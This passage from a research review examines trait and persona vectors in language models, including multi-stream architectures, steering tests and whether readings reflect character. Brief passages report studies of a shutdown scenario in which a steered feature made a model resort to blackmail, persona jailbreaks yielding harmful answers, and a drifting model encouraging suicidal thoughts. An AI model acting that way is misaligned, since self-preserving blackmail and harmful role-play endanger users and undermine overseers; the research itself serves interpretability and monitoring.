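Averaging only over the response avoids the first token, but differences in punctuation could have a similar effect. So could special tokens, such as the markers between turns, if researchers include them more often on one side of the comparison. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), which doesn't study traits, found that the first token's vector at layer 7 of Gemma 3 12B was 11 times the usual length. This made the model an exception on a measure of the stream's geometry, and rescaling the token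 vectors to equal length brought it into line with the other models.

The answer format can cause a similar imbalance in multiple-choice data. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) found a direction that reflected the polarity of the answer rather than the behaviour being studied. The difference between "Yes" and "No" cancels in the mean difference if "Yes" shows the behaviour in exactly half the questions, but 20% of it (0.6 − 0.4) remains if "Yes" shows the behaviour in 60% of them.

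Researchers can look for these problems by checking how much of a trait vector's squared length comes from its largest coordinates. In the example with texts of different lengths, one coordinate accounts for 96%, while an even share in Qwen2.5-7B would be 0.03%. Researchers can also set the largest coordinates to zero and see whether the readings change.

Nguyen and colleagues standardise each coordinate when comparing layers, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a coordinate from dominating just because its values are large, and works like a simple version of the covariance adjustment described earlier. But if the trait texts are consistently shorter than the controls, the groups will still differ along that coordinate after standardisation. Matching the lengths, or leaving out the few tokens with massive activations, addresses the cause.

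## Models with several residual streams

Every method described so far relies on the model keeping one residual stream per token. Some recent models keep several, usually four, so researchers no longer have one obvious vector to record at each token and layer.

In ordinary transformers, neighbouring deep layers tend to receive very similar inputs, which suggests that each extra layer contributes little. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance tried to fix this by running several residual streams in parallel and letting the model learn how each block connects to them.

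### One layer's update

A model with n streams starts with n copies of the token's embedding, x₁ to xₙ. Each attention block or MLP then uses three sets of learned weights:

- The read map has one number per stream, r₁ to rₙ, which sets how much that stream contributes to the block's input.
- The write map also has one number per stream, w₁ to wₙ, which sets how much of the block's output goes into that stream.
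- The mixing matrix M has n × n numbers and moves content between streams. Its entry Mᵢⱼ sets how much of the old stream j goes into the new stream i.

The block first reads its input u, and the model then updates every stream:

u = r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ

xᵢ′ = (Mᵢ₁x₁ + … + Mᵢₙxₙ) + wᵢ × block(u)

A full layer does this twice, once for attention and once for the MLP, with different weights each time. With one stream and every weight set to 1, this is the ordinary single-stream update.

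Suppose a model has two streams, x₁ = (2, 0) and x₂ = (0, 4), with read weights of 1 and 0.5. The block's input is their weighted sum, (2, 2). Suppose its output is (1, 1), the write weights are 1 and 0, and each stream keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% of the other's. The new streams are then (1.8, 0.4) + (1, 1) = (2.8, 1.4) and (0.2, 3.6).

The weights can be the same for every token, or the model can compute them from the current contents of the streams. Zhu and colleagues found that computing them worked better with four streams. In a 1-billion-parameter model, four streams raised average benchmark accuracy from 62.5% to 63.8%, while eight streams did no better than four.

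### The manifold-constrained version

Mixing happens at every block, so small effects compound. If each step made a signal 10% larger, 84 steps would make it about 3,000 times larger. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections, and training became unstable.

Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek solved this by requiring the mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1. The row constraint makes each new stream a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't amplify anything, while the column constraint ensures that each old stream's content is fully distributed among the new ones. The product of two such matrices also meets these constraints, so the same properties hold over any number of layers.

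They call the result manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. It reduced the peak amplification to about 1.6. The figure isn't exactly 1 because the model only approximates the constraint, by rescaling the columns and rows 20 times. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) satisfies the constraint exactly by averaging matrices that only reorder the streams. On MMLU, the 27B model scored 59.0% with a single stream, 63.0% with unconstrained hyper-connections and 63.4% with mHC.

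The constraint on columns also matters for measurement. If s is the sum of all the streams, mixing leaves it unchanged, so

s′ = s + (w₁ + … + wₙ) × block(u)

In the example above, the sum goes from (2, 4) to (3, 5), an increase equal to the block's output. The sum of the streams is therefore a running total of the blocks' outputs, like an ordinary residual stream, except that each output has its own weight.

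### Which released models have several streams

DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash both use mHC with four streams. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, each stream in V4-Flash has 4,096 dimensions, and the newer V4.1-Flash has four streams of 5,120.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two variants released by other companies, Tencent's Hy4-preview and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Hy4-preview uses identity hyper-connections, which *GHC* (2026) defines as a version with no mixing, so each stream carries its own content forward. The Qwen model has four branches with input-dependent gates. None of these models uses the original, unconstrained hyper-connections.

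### What to read

The bottleneck argument for reading the residual stream still holds for these models, but only for all the streams together. Anything less may leave out something that a later block uses. The main options for V4-Flash are:

| What to read | Numbers per token | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 4,096 | Misses whatever is only in the other three |
| All four, concatenated | 16,384 | The largest stream can drown out the others |
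| The sum of the streams | 4,096 | Opposite content in two streams cancels |
| The combination the next block reads | 4,096 | Leaves out content that only later blocks read |

A trait vector for the concatenated streams has four parts, so an activation's dot product with it is the sum of four dot products, one per stream. If the values in one stream are 10 times as large as in the others, its term will typically be 100 times as large, because both the activation and the mean difference are 10 times as large. Dividing each stream by its typical length first would prevent this.

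The sum has the opposite problem. If one block writes (1, 0) to the first stream and another writes (−1, 0) to the second, the sum doesn't change, but a later block that reads only the first stream still receives (1, 0).

The combination that a block reads is closest to what the model uses at that point, but it depends on the read weights as well as the streams. Suppose two streams stay close to (1, 0) and (0, 1) in every response, but the read weights are 0.8 and 0.2 on trait responses and 0.2 and 0.8 on controls. The mean difference is then (0.6, −0.6), although the streams have hardly changed. This difference might be a real sign of the trait, since the model processes the two kinds of response differently, but no stream contains that direction. Using the average read weights for every response would remove this effect. Each layer also has two such combinations, one for attention and one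 for the MLP.

One engineering result gives weak support for using the model's own weights. After its last layer, V4-Flash merges the four streams into one vector, using a gate for each stream that depends on the input. *HyperDFlash* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that reads V4-Flash's activations and predicts its next few tokens. When the small model used gates copied from V4-Flash, V4-Flash accepted an average of 3.69 tokens per round, compared with 2.14 for a generic version that learned its own way to compress the streams. But the two versions also differed in which layers they read and how they were trained, so the gates may not explain the improvement.

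### Streams that look alike but have different effects

Peng, Rai and colleagues (*Ablate and Rescue*, March 2026) tested what each stream contributes in a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters, which they trained themselves. They set two streams to zero at one layer and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. They then restored one of the two streams and measured again. If the divergence is 2 with both streams at zero and 0.5 after one is restored, restoring that stream has removed 75% of the divergence. They kept the read, write and mixing weights at their original values throughout.

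These are the average recoveries over all layers for three of the six pairs:

| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |

Streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, since either one can make up for most of the loss. Stream 3 recovers considerably more than stream 1, although the two have similar activations according to centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two sets of activations are in structure.

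Read weights could explain why similar streams have different effects. If two streams hold the same vector but later blocks read them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first contributes nine times as much. CKA also ignores the overall scale of each stream and any rotation between them. Two streams could therefore contain the same information in different directions, and later blocks might be able to use only one of the streams.

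A researcher might therefore detect sycophancy equally well in both streams, although only one affects the response. However, the model in this study was weak, passing a basic knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. Setting a stream to zero also creates activations that never occur in normal use, which could exaggerate some effects.

### One dominant stream in small models

If a model relied almost entirely on one stream, researchers could read that stream and ignore the rest. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov found nearly that much reliance on one stream in language models with 0.12 and 0.36 billion parameters (*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, June 2026). They mostly analyzed the smaller model, which has 12 layers and four streams.

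One stream supplied most of the input to the blocks and received most of their output. Its vectors also grew much longer than those of the other streams in the deeper layers. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder that uses the same features for all four streams, and assigned each feature to the stream where it was strongest. Most features belonged to stream 3 in the earliest layers and to stream 2 from layer 4 onwards.

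The streams also exchanged little after the first layers. The researchers trained versions of both models in which five out of every six mixing matrices did no mixing. On text like the training data, perplexity fell from 26.2 to 25.9 in the smaller model and stayed at 24.5 in the larger one. But on a different collection of web text, it rose from 51.0 to 55.2 in the larger model.

The proposed cause of the imbalance is that the streams start as identical copies of the embedding. A stream that gains a slight advantage early in training receives more output, grows longer and contributes more to later inputs, which reinforces its advantage. Giving each copy its own learned scaling made the streams more equal and lowered perplexity slightly. The imbalance also appeared in models with 2, 8 and 16 streams, though it was milder with 16.

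The streams start out interchangeable, so their numbering is arbitrary. A researcher would have to find the dominant stream again in every model, and perhaps after every training run.

### Changing streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied the released V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. Its developers trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, compared with about 1.3 billion for the 12-layer model above.

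They measured how many streams each block effectively uses. If pᵢ is stream i's share of the read or write weights, then

effective number of streams = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

Equal shares give 4, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. So a typical block reads mostly from about two streams and writes mostly to about two, but which streams these are varies between blocks. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight in 32 of the 44 blocks in the first 22 layers, while stream 2 or 3 had the largest in 36 of the 42 blocks after that. In 38% of blocks, the largest read weight and the largest write weight were on different streams.

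The streams also held different content. After the first layer, the average cosine similarity between two streams was about 0.40.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the weights without retraining the model, and measured perplexity on web text:

| Change | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep only the three largest read weights at each block | 2.4% |
| Keep only the two largest read weights | 12.1% |
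| Keep only the two largest write weights | 14.0% |
| Remove mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| Remove mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% |

Perplexity can understate the damage from keeping only two write weights, which cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 96% to 58%. Two streams get most of the write weight in each block, but the model still needs the others.

Reading a single stream is unreliable in V4-Flash, even though it has dominant streams, because they change at the middle layer, where researchers often read traits. A trait vector from stream 0 at that depth might miss much of the information that the next layers use. Reading a single stream is more reasonable in small models with one dominant stream, but the other streams may still hold part of a trait.

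Two of the results do make measurement easier. Since the streams hardly mix after layer 22, a researcher can treat each one as a separate running sum from there on and trace what each block adds to it. The routing is also fairly stable. Within a text, 87% of tokens on average shared the same top stream for reading at a given block. Average read weights may therefore be a good approximation, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test that. When they replaced the early mixing matrices with their averages, perplexity rose by only 0.2%.

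### No trait vectors yet

Nobody seems to have published trait vectors, role vectors or an Assistant Axis from a model with several residual streams. This gap matters because some of the most capable open models now use this design.

The closest work concerns properties other than character traits. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) uses a mean-difference direction from a model with four residual streams and about 320 billion parameters. Its authors knew of no earlier test of whether such directions remain valid with several streams. A blog post, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* (2026), describes a hobbyist tool that steers V4-Flash to be wordier or terser. The post calls this a toy example that a prompt could reproduce.

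A first study could extract a separate vector from each stream and compare the four options above on new responses, using d′ and a test of individual classifications. It would also need to choose which streams to steer. One advantage of adding the same vector to every stream is that mixing preserves the addition in all of them, because each row of the mixing matrix sums to 1. A vector added to one stream reaches the blocks that read that stream, and reaches other blocks only to the extent that mixing carries it into the streams they read.

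Researchers could also start from a single-stream model whose trait vectors they already know. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) added streams to OLMo-2 1B, kept its original weights fixed and trained only the new connections. The converted model starts out behaving almost like the original, so researchers could follow a known trait vector as the streams begin to differ.

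But this might be an easier case than V4-Flash, because the converted model's streams may be nearly identical. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, converted a text-search model in a similar way, and its streams stayed highly similar unless they were trained for different objectives. If the streams are nearly identical here too, all four options will give nearly the same reading, and the comparison won't show which one to use when the streams differ.

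## Does the reading measure character?

Suppose a response gets a high reading on a sycophancy vector. The model may be disposed to flatter people, but there are at least three other explanations, and each calls for a different test:

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The text displays the trait, whoever wrote it | Have the model read similar text by another author |
| The model is playing a part | Remove the instruction to play it, or ask about things the part doesn't cover |
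| The model is disposed to act this way | Ask new questions with no instruction to show the trait |
| The trait and control responses differed in style or topic | Match the two sets, or build a separate style vector and compare |

A model playing a flatterer produces flattering text, usually in a gushing style, so a trait reading could reflect the role, the content, the style, or several of these at once. Researchers compare trait vectors with random vectors and with vectors from shuffled labels to check that a result is better than chance.

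### Chance, style and topic

Moskvoretskii and colleagues built their vectors from one set of 20 questions and steered the model on a different set, without telling it to show the trait. The vectors still worked, so they weren't specific to the questions used to build them. The random and shuffled control vectors had little effect. For sycophancy, they lowered the trait score in eight of ten tests, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points.

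Shuffling doesn't test whether the vector represents the trait or just style, though. If every trait response contains exclamation marks, flipping labels at random spreads the exclamation marks over both groups along with the trait. The real vector would then outperform the shuffled one even if it represented only punctuation.

Those controls concerned steering, but *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* includes one for reading. The researchers used projections onto eight reasoning personas, such as a planner and a verifier, to predict whether a model's answer was correct. These projections predicted correctness, but projections onto random directions did about as well. A reading can therefore be predictive for reasons unrelated to what its vector is named after.

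*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) built separate vectors for persona and style to distinguish the two, using 12 contrasting pairs of each type per subject area. The persona pairs used sentences of matched length to describe, for example, a writer who gives reckless guidance and one who gives cautious guidance. The style pairs contrasted features such as formal with casual writing, or terse with florid. An earlier version had used the same formal–casual pair for every subject, which made the style vectors nearly identical across subjects and so exaggerated how consistent style was.

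Even after this correction, the style vectors overlapped more across subjects than the persona vectors did, so a direction's stability across subjects is weak evidence that it represents character.

Topic is hard to control for because many traits tend to show up in particular situations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested vectors on new prompts that changed the topic or genre. But its example pair for formality, a professional email about quarterly performance and a text to a friend about the quarter, also differs in audience and format.

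Danilov and colleagues found a similar problem with the SAE features that were active only when Gemma 3 4B wrote stories. About 60% of them passed a test that reworded the request but failed one in which the model simply continued an existing story. These features apparently responded to a request for a story rather than to storytelling.

### Text by another author

None of these studies directly compared trait readings on a model's own flattery with readings on someone else's. In the closest test, described earlier, Lu and colleagues found almost the same persona space when a base model only read a chat model's responses. Persona space must therefore at least partly describe characters in text.

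Beckmann and Butlin took readings along the Assistant Axis in a conversation where the user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to claim that it is conscious. In one version, they capped activations at the model's own tokens, which kept the model close to the Assistant. The readings at the user's tokens were nearly the same with and without capping. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns. The experiment covered only one conversation, but it is a good reason to leave out user tokens when averaging readings.

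Leaving them out doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can also write about other people. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found separate representations for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's. The directions for the current speaker overlapped with those from third-person stories. If traits work the same way, a kind model writing a villain's dialogue could get a high reading for malice.

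Readings don't always match the text either. In the study of reasoning personas, a second model labelled each paragraph with the persona it displayed. The researchers then ranked the eight personas by their projections and gave the paragraph a score of 1 if the labelled persona came first, 0.5 if it came second, 0.33 if it came third, and so on. A random order would score 0.34 on average.

| Model | Ranked by persona vectors | Most common labels first |
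|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Always ranking the most common labels first did better than using the vectors in two of the four models. The activations might contain reasoning that doesn't appear in the text, or the vectors might not be specific to the personas they are named after. A paragraph can also involve both planning and checking, which a single label can't describe.

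### Predicting drift and harm

A reading is more useful if it predicts something. Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in long conversations with each chat model they studied. The chat models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The researchers then converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict the projection of the next response. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous response. High projections tended to follow requests for checklists and technical explanations, while low ones tended to follow emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience.

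Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message, but a vector that partly measured topic would also be easy to predict from the message. A reply to a grieving user differs from a code review in subject and tone, whatever character the model is playing. Much of the 53% to 77% may come from lasting differences between kinds of conversation, which would also explain why the messages predict changes so poorly. Repeating the analysis within a single subject, such as therapy, would help separate character from topic.

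In a second test, the researchers combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to get 2,750 opening turns. They followed each one with 440 different harmful requests, such as a question about ransomware attacks. The projection of the first response correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the second turn at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so it accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate. Models whose first response projected near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

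The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant seems to make harmful traits possible without determining which traits the model adopts. A separate vector for malice might distinguish the two roles.

The role instruction could also explain the correlation. It was still in the conversation when the harmful request arrived, so it could have caused both the low projection and the harmful answer. Anyone who saw the word "demon" in the prompt could have made a similar prediction. The reading would be more valuable when no instruction states the role. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B's activations moved steadily away from the Assistant, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. That case is closer to what a monitor would need to catch, but it is only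 one conversation.

### Steering towards and away from the Assistant

If the Assistant Axis were only correlated with a model's character, moving activations along it should not change the model's behavior. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that chat models usually play while still identifying as an AI. They asked the models about their names and origins.

Qwen, playing an economist, normally gave Alibaba as its developer. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Llama took on human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma more often took on non-human ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

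Steering in the other direction made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of questions were asked without a persona. The steered models mostly still answered the question, but harmlessly. For example, when Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

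The axis therefore affects how fully a model takes on a role. This is good evidence that it measures more than topic, although the strange prose at high steering strengths suggests that it also reflects some style.

The researchers also used the axes from two chat models to steer base models, which haven't been trained to act as the Assistant. The base models completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to more completions about being a therapist or consultant and fewer about having a religious purpose. When the models described their own traits, they mentioned kindness and friendliness more often. Gemma also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama became less open to experience. So even the Assistant end of the axis is a mixture of traits, and the mixture differs between models.

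### What successful steering leaves open

Researchers often treat steering as proof that a vector represents its trait. *PERSONA*, for example, reports that, for most traits, steering strength correlates above 0.9 with answers to a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. This mostly shows that the vectors control how the model describes itself, because a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour poorly.

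Style vectors can also pass steering tests. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that traits affecting a response's overall style or structure tend to steer best. Bullet points, formal tone and capital letters were among the most effective, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the least. Because steering works for traits like bullet points, successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents character rather than style.

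*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) concludes that its trait directions encode dispositions rather than surface style. The researchers extracted eight directions separately, in four opposing pairs such as hostile and patient, and found that the two directions in each pair changed behaviour in roughly mirror-image ways. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this pattern. But hostile and patient people also write in opposite tones, so two style vectors could produce it too.

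A more basic reason why steering can't validate a reading is that vectors with the same effect on behaviour can give different readings. Suppose later layers respond only to the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream. Adding (2, 0) then has the same effect on behaviour as adding (2, 5). But the two vectors give different readings of an activation at (0, 3), which has a projection of 0 on the first and about 2.8 on the second. The study of non-identifiability mentioned above proves a result about this kind of ambiguity. Zeng and colleagues cite it as a reason not to assume that a working vector is the unique or complete representation of a trait.

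*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions for the Big Five traits were useful for detecting personality, but that their effect on behaviour depended strongly on context. Explicit personality instructions in the prompt consistently overrode steering, and in customer-service settings both steering and prompting had little effect. In these cases, adding the vector raises the reading without changing the behaviour, as in the study of long coding sessions described earlier.

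*The Steerable Self*, a 2026 comparison in small Llama chat models, tested several interventions. Adding a mean difference shifted Big Five traits in both directions and raised a judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with probe directions was unreliable, as in the studies of probes described earlier. So was directional ablation, which removes an activation's projection onto a direction:

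h ← h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1

Adding a vector tests whether a direction is enough to produce a trait, while ablation tests whether the model needs that direction to produce it. If ablation fails to remove the trait, other directions may also carry it. But ablation sets the projection to zero, and as explained earlier, a zero projection doesn't necessarily mean the trait is absent.

### Vectors older than the Assistant

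Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced trait vectors back through the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although later ones generally worked better. The results were similar in Apertus-8B, except that Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

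The traits emerged at different points in pretraining. The effect of the Evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end. The researchers suggest that Evil is common online and behaviourally simple, while humour takes more skill.

Later training changed how strongly Olmo expressed the traits. After training on example responses, only the Impolite vector had less effect on the model. The Evil and Sycophantic vectors had less effect after the next stage, which trained Olmo on preferences between responses. The vectors still worked, so the researchers argue that this training adjusts traits the model has already learned to represent instead of creating them.

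This is strong evidence that trait vectors aren't a by-product of Assistant training, but it also weakens the case that they measure the Assistant's character in particular. The early vectors came from third-person texts about the fictional Alex, yet the direction that distinguishes an evil Alex from a kind one also makes the chat model's own answers more evil. A high reading could therefore mean that the model is malicious, is playing someone malicious or is describing someone malicious.

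Some of the paper's examples suggest that the early vectors were also imprecise. One prompt asked how Alex would assess an overly optimistic plan. With the early sycophancy vector, the model wrote that Alex had been told of his great potential. The judge gave this 77 out of 100 for sycophancy, although Alex receives the praise instead of giving it. The early vector may have represented praise in general as much as a tendency to flatter.

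### Traits the procedure can't reach

Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits by how Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b responded to steering. A trait was "natural" if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. It was "steerable" if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10. It was "intractable" if the model started below 70 and gained little, or if the trait gave no usable vector.

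| | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

The six intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b include evil, the trait whose vector the researchers had to transfer from a fine-tuned version of the model. That version prioritizes completing the task over honesty and consent. Adding the transferred vector to the original model raised the average evil score to 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. This is close to 48.6, the maximum possible for that average on a 100-point scale, so most responses must have scored close to 0 or 100.

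This confirms that a failed extraction doesn't rule out a direction for the trait, but it doesn't show that the original model is disposed to be evil. Some responses still ended in refusal because the model's written reasoning identified that it was heading towards harmful content. The researchers had added the vector at every step, so the activations pointed towards evil even as the model refused.

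Steering upwards can't validate the vectors for the natural traits, because a trait that already scores 90 has little room to rise. These traits best describe the models' ordinary character. They include all nine traits for working as an agent, such as resourceful and collaborative, and, among the clinical traits, empathy and trustworthiness. Steering downwards would be a better test. Zeng and colleagues did not do that systematically, and they also left out random and shuffled vectors, so they limit their claims to behaviour.

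A character is also more than a list of separate traits. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of its 19 general traits. In 40 pairs, all of which combined two steerable traits, both traits ended up more than 20 points below the level each had reached alone. Some of this interference may come from using two vectors at full strength, but it shows that one can't assemble a persona by adding the vectors for its traits.

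### Representing a trait and acting on it

A model can represent a trait without acting on it. In May 2026, Anthropic described internal features that look alike by the usual methods but have different effects. When a model answered "Green" to a question about the colour of grass, two features for green were active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other didn't affect it. But when the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature made it give the code for blue.

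The researchers found the same pattern with desperation. They used a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one of them made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened. That feature was connected to later features for acting out of desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it.

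A trait vector could easily combine talking about a trait with acting on it. Suppose the first coordinate represents talking about desperation and the second represents acting on it. If trait responses average (2, 1) and controls average (0, 0), the trait vector is (2, 1), and the average trait response has a projection of 2.24 onto it. A counsellor's calm explanation of desperation, at (3, 0), has a projection of 2.68. The explanation gets a higher reading than the average trait response, even though it shows no tendency to act on desperation.

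Looking at a feature's later connections helps only modestly to tell such cases apart. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, it scored 0.46 when given examples of text that activate each feature, and 0.38 when also given the connections. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

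*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured the gap between representation and behaviour in a chat model that gives advice. A probe on the last prompt token identified which of three approaches suited the user's situation with 65.4% accuracy, but the model used the right approach in only 30.8% of its replies. The gap was largest when a challenging reply was appropriate. The probe identified 75% of these cases, but the model gave a challenging reply in 5%.

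Much of what the probe detected was already in the input embeddings, since a probe on those alone reached 59.9%. In a version of the model fine-tuned on human data, the probe's accuracy rose slightly to 67.8%, while the figure for the replies fell to 23.4%. A reading taken before the answer can therefore reflect what the situation calls for rather than what the model will do.

### Playing a part and having a disposition

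Beckmann and Butlin argue that a model playing a cruel character differs from a cruel model in how far the behaviour extends. The difference isn't obvious, since the consequences are the same if the model always plays the part. They cite research by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. Those representations changed more when narrow harmful training made a model broadly malicious. Beckmann and Butlin also cite a finding that an Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona does not.

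Researchers could test this by taking two responses with equal readings for malice, one from a model playing a shallow role and one from a model with a deeply induced persona, and asking each model for help with something unrelated. If the model in the shallow role refuses and the one with the deep persona complies, the reading alone does not measure the disposition.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes another control, for traits that appear after training. Researchers take a copy of the model from before the training and put the training examples, or a description of the training, in its prompt. This "told copy" helps show whether reading about the training is enough to produce the change. A negative result counts only if the copy can use such descriptions in another task. Even then, the training might have strengthened a character the model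 had learned from text. The paper argues that testing this possibility requires intervening on the persona itself.

Danilov and colleagues studied how much of the Assistant remains when Gemma 3 4B plays one of four roles, such as an English teacher or a dog. Features for Assistant-like behaviour, such as offering help, were active in 82% of Assistant responses on average and 57% of role-play responses. One feature for validating the user's emotions was active in nearly every response in all four roles. These features were almost entirely inactive in stories.

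They conclude that a role adds to the Assistant instead of replacing it, and that story characters lack this shared core. But the comparison is weakened by a difference in the prompts. Many of the Assistant and role-play samples contained the same emotional message from a user, while the story prompts only asked for a story, so a feature for comforting the user had little to respond to in the story samples. Steering gives the conclusion some independent support, since most of the features for Assistant-like behaviour affected roles but not story characters.

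The study also found features that might separate playing a part from speaking as the Assistant. One was active in only 4.3% of the Assistant's responses, but in 45% of the teacher's and at least 97% of the other three roles'. Suppressing it made the model sound like an assistant attempting a role. In the Assistant setting, it was active more often when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), and the model sometimes became theatrical. When a trait vector's reading rises, a monitor could check such a feature to see whether the model is immersed in a part.

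### Whose character is it?

A disposition has to belong to something, but a deployed model takes part in many conversations at once, on many machines, and can change character within any of them. Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these, if any, we should count as a single mind, and consider three answers plausible.

On the virtual instance view, the individual is the model running on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. One argument for this view is that attention carries more than the visible text from one token to the next. For instance, Claude can choose "rabbit" as a rhyme before it writes the line, and attention carries that plan forward. On this view, the individual stays the same even if the model changes character halfway through the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain but who remained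 the same person.

On the instance-persona view, each stretch of a conversation in one persona is a separate individual. Individuals defined this way have consistent values, and their behaviour is easier to predict. But a new individual would begin with access to another's plans and beliefs. It might also exist only on and off, if the persona is inactive while the model reads the user's messages.

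On the model-persona view, the individual is the set of mechanisms that produces a given persona across conversations. If someone lost a long chat with a character and later brought the character back in a new chat, they would be talking to the same individual. But the two chats would share no memories, and the same individual could believe contradictory things in different chats. The view also requires personas to occupy distinct regions of persona space instead of shading into each other. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three such regions: the Assistant, an evil persona and one that claims to be conscious.

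Other philosophers reject all three. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Jonathan Birch thinks that the steps of a conversation have too little in common to form a lasting individual, so the apparent character is an illusion. David Chalmers prefers to count the whole conversation as one individual, even if the provider switches models partway through. One could also say that personas are just personalities, which an individual can change and many individuals can share. Danilov and colleagues also do not settle whether their roles are altered versions of the Assistant or new speakers built partly from the same components.

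The choice of view affects which readings researchers should average. Suppose a conversation has ten responses with a reading of 4 on the Assistant Axis, followed by ten with a reading of −4. The average is 0, but none of the responses has that reading. On the virtual instance view, one individual changed from 4 to −4, and that change is the useful result. On the instance-persona view, the conversation contains two individuals with separate readings. On the model-persona view, researchers should compare each half with other conversations in which the same persona appears.

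A second experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that no single reading captures a persona completely. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to claim consciousness and, without changing the text, edited only the keys and values that attention had stored for the model's earlier responses, shifting them towards the Assistant. When they asked the model ten times who it was, the unedited version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited version always called itself a language model. Part of what makes the model continue in a character is therefore stored at earlier tokens, which a reading of the latest response doesn't include.
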